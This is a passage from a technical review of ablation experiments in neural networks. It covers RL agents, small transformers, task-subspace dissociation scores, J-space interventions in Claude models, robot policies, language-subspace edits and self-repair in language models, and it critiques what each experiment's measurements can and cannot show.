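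Each ablation set a block of neighbouring units in one layer to zero. The block covered between 5% and 90% of the layer and was moved along it from one ablation to the next. The order of the units in the layer is arbitrary, so each block amounts to a random set of units, and zeroing it doesn't test a candidate subspace. Zeroing many of the blocks reduced the agent's return (its total reward over an episode), but zeroing some made no difference or even increased it.

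For three ablations on the cart task, they recorded one layer's activations at all 1,000 steps of an episode and used UMAP to embed them together with the intact agent's activations. They fitted a separate map for each ablation, so positions on different maps aren't comparable.

In the case where the return didn't fall, the damaged agent still went through the normal stages. Its activations followed one path while the pole swung up, then jumped to another as the agent steadied it. During balancing, they switched back and forth between two paths, which merged when the cart and pole were nearly still and separated again when the pole began to tip.

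The other two ablations each cut the return to about half. In one, the agent dropped the pole soon after raising it and tried again, and its activations never formed the two balancing paths. In the other, the pole fell and then spun at high speed until the end of the episode, and the activations moved in a circle. The trajectories therefore distinguished two kinds of failure with similar returns, but a plot of the pole's angle over time would have done so too, without using hidden states.

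The trajectory adds more in the case where the agent tried again. Its path was already slightly off during the first swing, before the pole fell. This could be an early sign of trouble that the return doesn't show, but the evidence is weak:

- UMAP is unreliable for small distances, and Meyes and colleagues report no distances in the full space.
- If the embedded layer includes the units they set to zero, the subtraction alone would move the points from the first step. The paper doesn't specify whether they left those units out.
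- They also don't specify whether the paired episodes began with the cart and pole in the same position.

The paper doesn't mention an early gap for the ablation that left the return intact, which counts a little against the mechanical explanation. But that ablation may have silenced units that were mostly inactive anyway.

The network in Meyes and colleagues' agent has no memory, so it gives the same activations whenever it receives the same observation. They were surprised that the activations differed so much between very similar moments of balancing, and suggest that the same state may produce different activations depending on when it occurs. The lack of memory rules this out. The two balancing paths more likely reflect small differences in the observation, such as which way the pole is falling. Because the activations depend only on the current observation, the agent's path of hidden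 states is only a transformed version of its observations. Separating how much of the later divergence comes from the damage and how much from the fallen pole requires replaying the damaged agent's observations to the intact network.

They also tested whether correlations between each unit's activity and the agent's actions over an episode could provide a simpler sign of failure, but found no general pattern. On the cart task, ablations that made these correlations unusually strong and varied tended to lower the return. However, ablating one block of units caused a failure and made the correlations unusually weak, and in a task with only a pendulum, stronger correlations accompanied higher returns.

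Li and colleagues' recurrent agents have memory, so their hidden states can carry information that isn't in the current observation. The injection test used mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent sees only the nine squares around it. Li and colleagues took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on the best route and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode.

| Starting state | Most common time to settle |
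|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 steps |
| The full settled state | about 50 steps |
| Top correlated dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Top correlated dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

This is a strong test of the subspace because the last two rows act as controls for each other. The top dimensions are a small part of the state, and randomising everything else did no visible harm, so the amount of noise alone can't explain the loss of the advantage in the last row. The figures are the peaks of histograms, so a minority of runs could have behaved differently.

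But the test measures only the time to settle, and Li and colleagues don't show the hidden states after the injection. They used the trajectory only to set up the test, taking both the state to inject and the dimensions to test from the loops in the hidden states. Following the states after the injection could have shown whether the random values die out or persist without affecting anything, and whether the agent enters the original loop at once or reaches the same route through a different loop.

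A separate experiment of theirs comes closer to answering this. They ran pairs of episodes that differed only by a tiny push to the state at one moment, and followed the distance δ between the two runs. Their measure is the average of

log(δ at the next step / δ at this step)

A negative value means the runs come back together. The value was mostly negative in trained networks and positive in networks with random weights. Stronger pushes to the hidden state or the environment moved the path off its loop briefly, and then it returned.

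These paths show that the network corrects disturbances to its own memory, which a final score can't show. However, a tiny push near the loop is very different from randomising most of the state, so the result only suggests what happened in the injection test. The measure also can't show when two runs diverge, because adding up the logarithms cancels every distance except the first and the last. For example, a pair with distances 1, 8, 0.5 gets the same value as a pair with distances 1, 0.7, 0.5. Finding a brief detour after an ablation requires the distance at each step.

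### Transformers

UMAP coordinates have no meaning of their own, so it's hard to interpret a path that moves left. For their small transformers, Yan and colleagues built a map on which every position has a known meaning. The transformers infer a hidden task from a sequence, and three main tasks made up most of the training data. The vectors for these tasks add up to zero, so they form the corners of a triangle around the origin.

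Yan and colleagues projected the hidden state onto the plane of this triangle after each new token. As the intact model processed more of a sequence, the state moved towards the corner for the correct task. Its position closely matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to the three tasks given the tokens so far, with the centre representing equal probabilities and each corner representing certainty about one task.

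They then moved states to randomly chosen points in the triangle without changing the rest of each state. For sequences in which each token depends on the one before it (Markov chains), the average gap between the model's predictions and those appropriate to the chosen point fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they used the same plane but assigned the corners to the wrong tasks, the gap fell only to between 0.14 and 0.20. So the position within the plane, which the map shows, does affect the model's behaviour.

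Unfamiliar tasks gave very different paths, which went well outside the triangle in models that had also trained on 1,024 rarer tasks. This is expected if the model handles such tasks mostly in other directions. Yan and colleagues suppressed the plane to see which tasks the model got worse at, and also searched outside it for directions whose removal would worsen performance on the rarer tasks. The table gives the increase in loss as a share of what the model normally gains from reading the context, so 100% means it loses the whole benefit.

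| Type of sequence | Task plane suppressed: main tasks | Task plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions outside the plane reduced performance by only 2 to 3%. These figures are averages over middle layers, where the separation was clearest. In the early layers of the regression model and the last layers of all three models, suppressing the other directions also badly reduced performance on the main tasks.

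The losses above 100% look strange at first, since a model that ignored the context entirely should lose only 100%. The geometry of the triangle suggests an explanation. Yan and colleagues multiplied the part they subtracted by 1.5 for dice, 2 for regression and 2.5 for Markov chains. Call the three corners a, b and c. Since a + b + c = 0, a state at corner a that loses 1.5 times its component in the plane ends up at

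a − 1.5a = −0.5a = (b + c)/2

This point is halfway between the other two corners, assuming the rest of the state has no component in the plane. On this map, it represents certainty that the task isn't a, even though a is the correct task. Subtracting the component once would have left the state at the centre, which represents no information about the task. So at least part of the damage probably comes from pointing the model at the wrong tasks. The numbers show that the model responds strongly to this plane, but they overstate how much damage would come from only removing the information.

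Yan and colleagues didn't plot the paths of ablated runs, so this is a testable prediction. Testing it would require plotting states from a layer after the ablated one. At the ablated layer itself, plain removal puts every state at the same point in the plane, so the plot would show a complete collapse whatever the network did afterwards.

Their results also contain a likely case of "holds, shifts". In the Markov model, the small part of an unfamiliar task's state that lies in the plane carries information about that task. The task's statistics predicted the state's coordinates in the plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside it. Suppressing the plane removes or distorts this information, but it hardly affected the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks. The exact effect is unclear, because the paper reports 13% as the average over three middle layers but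 about 0 to 1% for the same layers individually. Either way, someone who saw only the shifted path could easily conclude that the model needed this information.

The intact paths looked similar in 11 of 12 pretrained language models, but Yan and colleagues did not ablate any of these models. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a growing list of statements by one of three personas. The weight of the correct persona in the hidden state rose from 0.33 with no statements to about 0.95 after 128. In a version with yes-or-no questions and five personas, this weight correlated at 0.92 with how strongly the model favoured the answers that the persona would give, so the path mostly agreed with what the answers already showed.

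An ablation can also change a trajectory just by subtracting part of the hidden states, without any response from the network. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a model's hidden states are at tokens some distance apart. Their measure, the autocorrelation, is the average dot product between the two states after centring and rescaling. It tends to be higher in deeper layers, and they propose that this is because deeper layers represent more abstract things, such as the topic, which stay the same over many tokens.

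They tested this in five language models using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They picked features that stayed active over long stretches of text. Within each stretch, they removed the feature's direction from every token's state except the last token's, and measured how much less similar those states became to the last one.

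| What they removed | Change in average autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | −3% to −13% |
| Three persistent features | −4% to −24% |
| All active features | −44% to −68% |
| One active feature that didn't persist | 0 to −0.7% |

The drop is real, but it follows from the definition of the dot product. Take the states (2, 1) and (3, −1), with a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5. Removing the first number from the earlier state leaves (0, 1), and the dot product becomes −1. The change, −6, is just the product of the two first numbers, 2 × 3, with a minus sign. In general, removing a direction of length one changes the dot product by

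−(component of the earlier state) × (component of the last state)

If a feature is strongly active at both tokens, removing it will almost always reduce the similarity. If it has faded by the last token, removing it barely changes the similarity, so the formula predicts the control result too. The saved states of the intact model are enough to calculate all of this. The experiment shows how much of the similarity lies along persistent features, which supports Cagnetta and Acevedo's account of where the similarity comes from. But it doesn't measure the model's behaviour, so it can't show that the model uses these features to remember the topic.

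Their experiment on artificial sentences does compare the trajectory with performance, but across training and without an ablation. Each sentence came from a tree of hidden symbols, in which higher symbols determine longer stretches of tokens. The model's loss fell in stages, one for each level of the tree. At each stage, the autocorrelation in one of the deeper layers extended to longer distances, matching the newly learned level. Here too the trajectory confirms what the loss shows, since each stage's loss already matches the theoretical value for a model that has learned that many levels. Nobody knows those theoretical values for ordinary text, so the autocorrelation could be more informative there.

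Cagnetta and Acevedo worked at the deepest layer for which a sparse autoencoder was available, which leaves few later layers in which to follow the effect of their ablation. To combine the ablation with trajectory analysis, one could remove the persistent features at a middle layer instead, run the rest of the model, subtract the mechanical part of the shift, and check whether the later states still stay similar over long distances. The effect on behaviour could be measured by comparing the model's loss on words that depend on the topic with its loss on words that depend only on the previous few tokens.

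## Which abilities fail and which survive

The size of the loss is weak evidence of what an ablation removed. Zeroing the whole hidden state would cause a very large loss without showing where any ability resides. A result is more informative when one ability fails and another survives, and more informative still when a second ablation has the reverse effect. To compare such results across networks, we need a score that rewards the intended damage and penalises any other damage.

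### The double-dissociation index

Saha and colleagues use a score that takes the worst case on both sides. Suppose subspace A should serve task 1 and subspace B should serve task 2. Removing each subspace gives one intended drop in accuracy, on its own task, and one collateral drop, on the other task. Then

index = smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop

and a negative result counts as zero. The table shows average accuracies for their ten motion and colour networks.

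| What they removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

Taking the worst case stops a difference in difficulty from looking like a dissociation. If motion were the more fragile task, either removal might lower performance by 0.4 on motion and 0.1 on colour. The smaller intended drop would be 0.1 and the larger collateral drop 0.4, so the index would be zero.

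These networks choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy can therefore fall by about 0.37 before it reaches chance, and the index of 0.278 is three quarters of that. In the networks trained on eleven tasks, a randomly chosen direction counts as correct only one time in five, so accuracy can fall further. Comparing raw scores between the two experiments would therefore be misleading.

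An index of zero is ambiguous too. The single regression axes for motion and colour score about zero because removing them barely affected performance, but a set of neurons can also score zero because removing it breaks both tasks. The four separate drops distinguish these cases, so they should be reported next to the index.

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing every dimension outside the two subspaces, which meant at least 156 of the 256 dimensions at every block size that Saha and colleagues tried. Each task lost about 15 points, much less than it lost when they removed its own subspace. They conclude that the dimensions outside the subspaces hold information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the blocks. General disruption from such a large removal could also explain the loss, and they don't report removing equally many random dimensions for comparison.

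### One pair of tasks out of three

The highest scores come from the networks trained on eleven tasks, for responding opposite to a stimulus and comparing two stimuli, which share no computation. In the networks with tanh units, whose values stay between −1 and 1, neurons scored 0.00 and subspaces scored up to 0.47. In the networks with softplus units, whose values are always positive and have no upper limit, neurons scored 0.59, rotated subspaces scored 0.73, and subspaces that can meet at angles other than 90° scored 0.70.

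How specialised the units are explains much of this difference, because lesioning neurons works when most of them serve a single task. Saha and colleagues measured specialisation by taking the variance of a unit's activity during task A, subtracting its variance during task B, and dividing by the sum of the two variances. A unit that varies only during A scores 1, and one that varies equally during both scores 0. They counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below -0.5. By that measure, 74% of the softplus units were specialised, but only 30% of the tanh units were.

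They also tested two pairs of tasks that do share computation. One pair was the comparison task and a version with a delay between the stimuli, which also needs memory. The other was the comparison task and a version in which the network has to ignore a second set of stimuli. The table gives the best index for the most flexible kind of subspace, over every size and limit on stretching they tried.

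| Pair of tasks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| No shared computation | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| One task contains the other | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Shared core, different demands | 0.048 | 0.002 |

The low scores are reassuring because they show that a flexible map can't create a dissociation between just any two tasks. But they also limit the claim that these networks are modular, since the evidence for it comes from a single pair of tasks chosen to have nothing in common. The scores in the first row are probably slightly high, because they match the headline scores of 0.70 and 0.47, which are the best of many settings. Saha and colleagues also report no spread across networks for them.

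For the pair in which one task contains the other, a double dissociation is nearly impossible by definition, because anything that destroys the comparison will harm both tasks. At best, removing a memory subspace would harm the delayed task and spare the immediate one, and that result scores zero on the index. So a zero here doesn't show that the network lacks a separate memory subspace.

### Images and sentences: retrieval instead of ablation

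According to the abstract of the same paper, content and style dissociate under "subspace ablation" in vision models, as do syntax and meaning in language models. However, in those experiments Saha and colleagues kept one block of the transformed state at a time and looked at which inputs lay close together in it. They did not remove a subspace from a running model and measure what the model could no longer do.

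The vision experiments used 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 artistic styles, so every image had 99 partners with the same content and 99 with the same style. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. The equivalent ratio for content was 5. Rotations gave ratios of 7 for style and 2.6 for content, while sets of neurons gave ratios close to 1 for both, as expected if the blocks didn't differ. Shuffling the labels during training also reduced the ratios to about 1. In ResNets, an older family of vision models, style retrieval was weak with every kind of map.

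They also tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from which digit it shows. This failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit.

The language results look similar. The test on GPT-2 XL compared how often each block retrieved a sentence's counterpart. When the counterpart was a sentence with the same grammar, the syntax block's advantage, as a share of its own accuracy, was 0.95 with the flexible map and zero with sets of neurons. When the counterpart was a paraphrase, the meaning block's advantage was 0.79 with the flexible map and zero with sets of neurons.

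These results show that a linear map can separate content and style well enough to build an image search on either one. It is still unknown whether the model itself uses the two blocks separately. Saha and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest projecting out the content block and checking whether object recognition fails while texture judgments survive. The test would also need an earlier layer than the second-to-last one, which they mostly read, because almost no computation remains there for an ablation to disrupt.

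### A small part of the state with a large effect

The J-space experiments intervene on Anthropic's Claude models while they run. The J-space consists of sums of a few "token vectors", each of which promotes one word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept such as "soccer" into a J-space part, built from at most 16 token vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically carried 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

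They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token they swapped the chosen item for another, using either the J-space part of the concept vector or the remainder. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with pure token vectors.

This comparison is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. The token vectors come from measuring what makes the model output a word, so we would expect them to affect its output. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled both parts to the same length. In the original vector, a part with 6 to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling made it roughly four times stronger relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of the two parts at equal strength, rather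 than how much each contributes in normal use.

A better test uses concepts that the model must use but does not output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer that the animal is a spider. Replacing the "spider" token vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. For each of 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unstated step by averaging states from prompts that imply it in different ways, without using the token vectors.

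| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Token vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

Here the remainder has a considerable effect on its own, but most of that effect disappears when later layers can't pass the change into the J-space. This suggests the J-space lies on the main route from the unspoken step to the answer. But the swaps often failed in another test, which applied each one, such as China for France, to four different questions, including the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

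### Which tasks need the J-space

To test whether the J-space carries everything the model knows, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether changing it would change everything the model does. They used eight short passages, each in a language that the text never names. They gave the model four kinds of task about each passage and replaced the token vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, for example Spanish with French.

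| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | Answer changes to French |
| Use the language to find something else, such as a famous author | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Still correct |

The first two changed on essentially every trial, and the last two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" was readable in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, so an observer can read this information whether or not the task depends on it. Difficulty does not explain this difference well, since naming the language of a passage is a very easy task.

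But they swapped the vectors only at the tokens of the question and left the Spanish passage intact. The model could have taken the language for its continuation directly from the passage, perhaps even through the J-space at those earlier tokens.

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with a fixed line width and replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, this time at every token. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and it gave S instead of F as the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke its lines in the same place as before. However, the counts hardly appeared in the J-space during that last task, so the swap barely changed the model's state and the unchanged line breaks are weak evidence. They still fit the researchers' account, in which the model brings a count into the J-space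 only when a question requires it.

The researchers also tried removing the J-space's contents. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active token vectors, except those for words the intact model was about to say. This changed most next-word predictions on ordinary text far less than it changed answers to two-step questions. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

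- *Close to normal even with the widest band of layers:* multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- *Well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation:* decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, and writing sonnets.
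- *In between:* school maths problems, which survived much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the split as one between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. A simpler explanation still needs to be ruled out, which is that removing vectors that promote words may just make it harder for the model to come up with words it hasn't been given. The second group of tasks requires this, while every task in the first group lets the model choose between given options or copy from the text. Trivia questions fit this explanation, because they're in the second group even though they mostly need one fact and no chain of reasoning. The maths results are evidence against it, because written solutions held up better than bare answers despite requiring far more words. Giving the two-step questions as multiple choice would test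 the explanation directly.

This is also only a single dissociation. Nobody removed a second set of directions that destroyed grammar judgments and spared two-step reasoning, so the double-dissociation index would be zero. The tasks that failed may have done so partly because they are easier to break. The control that removed random directions doesn't rule this out, because ten random directions usually carry much less of the state than ten chosen for being strongly active.

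In a more tightly controlled experiment, removing the ten most active vectors in roughly the first third of the J-space's working layers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about its own stream of consciousness in a flat, mechanical tone, though still fluently. Random changes of the same size barely changed the tone. The tone also flattened when the model described other people's experiences, so the effect wasn't specific to reports about itself. The model's stories lost much of their experiential language, but their quality grades fell only slightly. In Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the text became incoherent before its tone changed.

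### How others read the J-space results

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, summarises a commentary on these experiments by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Dehaene helped develop the theory that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it through a shared "global workspace". He and Naccache distinguish making information available for many uses from monitoring one's own knowledge and errors. They see strong evidence of the first in the J-space and early signs of the second.

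They also list differences from the brain. The J-space is a sparse set of directions in units that also serve other functions, whereas their theory involves dedicated neurons with long-range connections. Claude also lacks autonomous recurrent activity and lasting memory of events. The first difference matters most for ablation, because removing a direction from shared units can damage unrelated features that overlap with it.

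*J-Space* is more cautious, noting that the separation between what fails and what survives isn't absolute, because stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can also damage coherence.

The article also applies the reading method to the spider example in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word at layers 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The older logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. This suggests that the method can recover an unspoken step in a model from another company, though the evidence is a single prompt. Because the method only reads the concept and doesn't remove it, the result doesn't show whether Gemma relies on the concept or which tasks would survive without it.

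### Robot policies: a good design with unverified numbers

Singh and colleagues apply the same logic to models that control a simulated robot arm. They trained the models on separate segments of movement, such as picking up a peg or inserting it, then tested them on tasks that combined objects and movements in new ways. Before each new task, the model received three demonstrations but no further training.

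Removing the four dimensions that a probe uses to identify the type of movement roughly halved the reported success rate of the model OpenVLA on the new tasks, from 0.62 to 0.30. Removing four random dimensions lowered it only to 0.60. On familiar tasks, removing the probe's dimensions lowered success only from 0.84 to 0.79. A second model, π0.5, shows nearly the same pattern on the new tasks, with a success rate of 0.66 without ablation, 0.64 after removing random dimensions and 0.34 after removing the probe's dimensions.

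These ablation results are among the numbers that the paper marks as unverified. If they are correct, the subspace matters for recombining known movements and much less for repeating learned tasks. In the paper's test of subspace size, the effect levels off at four dimensions and barely grows at 8 and 16. But a probe for four types of movement supplies only four directions, and the paper doesn't explain where the extra directions came from.

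Even with verified numbers, the comparison would need improvement. The new tasks came with three demonstrations and the familiar ones with none, so the two sets differ in more than novelty. Singh and colleagues also report no random-subspace control for the familiar tasks. A second ablation, such as one of the dimensions that encode which object the robot is holding, could show whether the reverse pattern exists.

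### When an ablation improves the score

An improvement in one ability can also mask damage to others. Some researchers have reported that language models solve maths problems in other languages slightly better when the subspace that encodes the language is weakened. The proposed explanation is that differences between languages interfere with a shared reasoning process. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) checked what such an edit removes and what else it changes.

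The subspace was built from the average states for the same problems in eleven languages, so it has at most ten dimensions. After it was completely removed from recorded states, new probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in all four models. The subspace therefore fails the refit check badly. In three of the models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24 and 36%, so someone who ran only that probe would have thought the removal largely successful.

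For generation, they edited Qwen2.5-7B more gently. Their standard edit subtracted 30% of the language component in the middle layers and added 30% in the upper layers, at every token of the prompt. This rescales the component without deleting it, so it can't show whether the model needs the information. They tested 37 combinations of subspace, strength and type of edit, and scored each answer for correctness and for whether it was in the language of the problem.

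| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, half the standard strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One dimension, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit with the highest accuracy gained 3 points, but it made the model answer in the wrong language a fifth of the time. When only correct answers in the right language were counted, it scored almost 9 points lower than no edit. Requiring both serves the same purpose as the collateral term in the double-dissociation index.

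The one-dimensional edit improved the combined score by 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues chose the edit using the same problems they evaluated it on, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new ones. None of the 37 combinations used a random subspace, so it is unclear whether any small disturbance would have improved the score as much.

Part of the accuracy gain could come from the 512-token limit on each run, which cut off 79% of the Telugu answers and 37% of the Bengali answers when no edit was made. Text in those scripts tends to take more tokens than English, so a model that drifts into English may finish more of its answers within the limit.

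Punglia and colleagues then changed only the prompt, without modifying the hidden states. They kept the maths problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the nine other languages.

| Model | English: correct | English: right language | Chinese: correct | Chinese: right language |
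|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +1.8 | −64.7 | +3.4 | −95.5 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +1.9 | −80.4 | −1.7 | −77.3 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +1.4 | −72.4 | +0.4 | −50.9 |
| R1-Distill | +1.1 | −22.5 | +2.6 | −31.1 |
| GLM-Z1 | +6.5 | −76.8 | −0.3 | −72.8 |

The earlier study of the language subspace reported accuracy gains of 0.9 to 2.4 points. English prompts produced gains about as large or larger in every model without changing any hidden states, and Chinese prompts did so in two models. A gain of this size is therefore poor evidence that an edit has removed interference with the model's reasoning.

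However, the prompts don't completely explain the earlier study's results. That study's edits preserved or slightly improved the ability to answer in the right language, while the new prompts made it far worse. The two studies also generated and scored answers differently, and Punglia and colleagues say that the losses they found don't change how the earlier gains should be interpreted. The prompts do reproduce the trade-off in Punglia and colleagues' own most accurate edit.

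Keeping the English examples but adding a request to answer in the original language largely undid that trade-off in GLM-Z1. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language rose from about 15% to 72% in each of two runs with different random seeds. The ordinary prompts, with examples in the original language, scored 70% in one run and 74% in the other, so the English examples gave no consistent benefit once answers had to be in the right language.

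## Compensation and misleading interventions

A network may normally use a subspace for an ability yet keep that ability after the subspace is ablated, because other parts of the network can compensate through self-repair. Ablation can also disrupt something else in the network, making a subspace it never uses look necessary. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on attention heads, layers and neurons, or from activation patching, so applying it to subspace ablation requires extrapolation.

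### How a network makes up for a loss

To measure self-repair, you first need to know how much damage to expect. Whatever a component writes at the last token raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens, and the amount it adds to the right token's score is its direct effect. If no later component reacts to the ablation, the score should fall by exactly that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

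self-repair = change in the score − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it produced on other prompts. After they ablated the attention layer at depth 18, the attention layer at depth 20 raised the score of the model's preferred answer much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected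 that such spare capacity comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the ablation improved the score.

The final normalization causes part of this repair, without any component reacting to the ablation. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the division magnifies whatever is left. If the right token's score is 10, the head adds 0.5 of it, and the magnification is 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to this effect as a rough indication,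 but they describe the figure sometimes as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect.

Another part of the compensation comes from components that normally cancel some of what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, their net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of this compensation, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

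A later component can also take over the function of an ablated one. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads known as name movers contribute much of that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the lead fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had gained, so other components may have compensated for the freezing.

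### Finding the backup

A backup that does little in the intact model is hard to find there. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads didn't expose the backups, even when it did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

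The same idea works for subspaces. After removing candidate A, you can look for a subspace B whose removal does much more harm than it would with A intact. If removing either one alone has little effect but removing both destroys the ability, then neither single removal showed that the network could do without the information in the removed subspace.

The evidence is weaker beyond the name task. Twelve tests covered four kinds of mechanism. In eleven of them, the growth in a head's effect correlated with the repair it carried, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

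### A switch or a constant opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation after an ablation follows a fixed rule that also operates in the intact model, rather than coming from a "backup" component that switches on after a failure. They studied four language models that classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the classification.

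They paired every true statement with a false version, which gives each of these neurons two natural values per pair. Then they set the neurons to values between and beyond those two, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, which is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The constant "own" is what the direction contributes at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the neuron.

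Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −1. The direction contributes −0.8 in the intact model, 0.2 at the halfway point, and 1.2 after a full swap. Someone who measured it only before and after an ablation would see a component that worked against the right answer and then began to support it, even though its contribution follows the same line throughout.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

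This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. However, the four larger models did only one task, and the directions came from a search for directions that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". The response is also linear only between the two natural values, and it levels off beyond a full swap. Gong and colleagues' backups fit the graded account reasonably well too. They already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were removed.

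For an ablation study, both accounts have the same consequence, which is that the drop in performance understates what the removed part was contributing.

### What the path shows of a repair

The trajectory can show at which layer the missing content returns, once the experimenter subtracts the mechanical shift, which is the part of the change that comes from the removal itself. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) combines ablation with layer-by-layer measurement to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted inputs depends on particular attention heads. It replaces the attention pattern of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with an even average over the current and earlier tokens, then records token agreement at every layer and final accuracy.

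But some repairs are hard to detect from the path. Rescaling happens when the model reads the residual stream, so the final score can partly recover while no later component writes anything different. This is visible in the length of the final state but not in a plot of directions. A backup may also write the answer in directions other than those the experimenter removed. The distance to the intact path then stays large even though the behaviour has recovered.

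You can't tell from the trajectory after a single ablation whether a component has switched on or stopped opposing the answer, because both change the later states in the same direction. To tell them apart, you need to ablate at several strengths. To test whether a response preserved the behaviour, you have to block that response, for example by freezing the later components at the outputs they produce without the ablation.

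### Recovery through the model's own text

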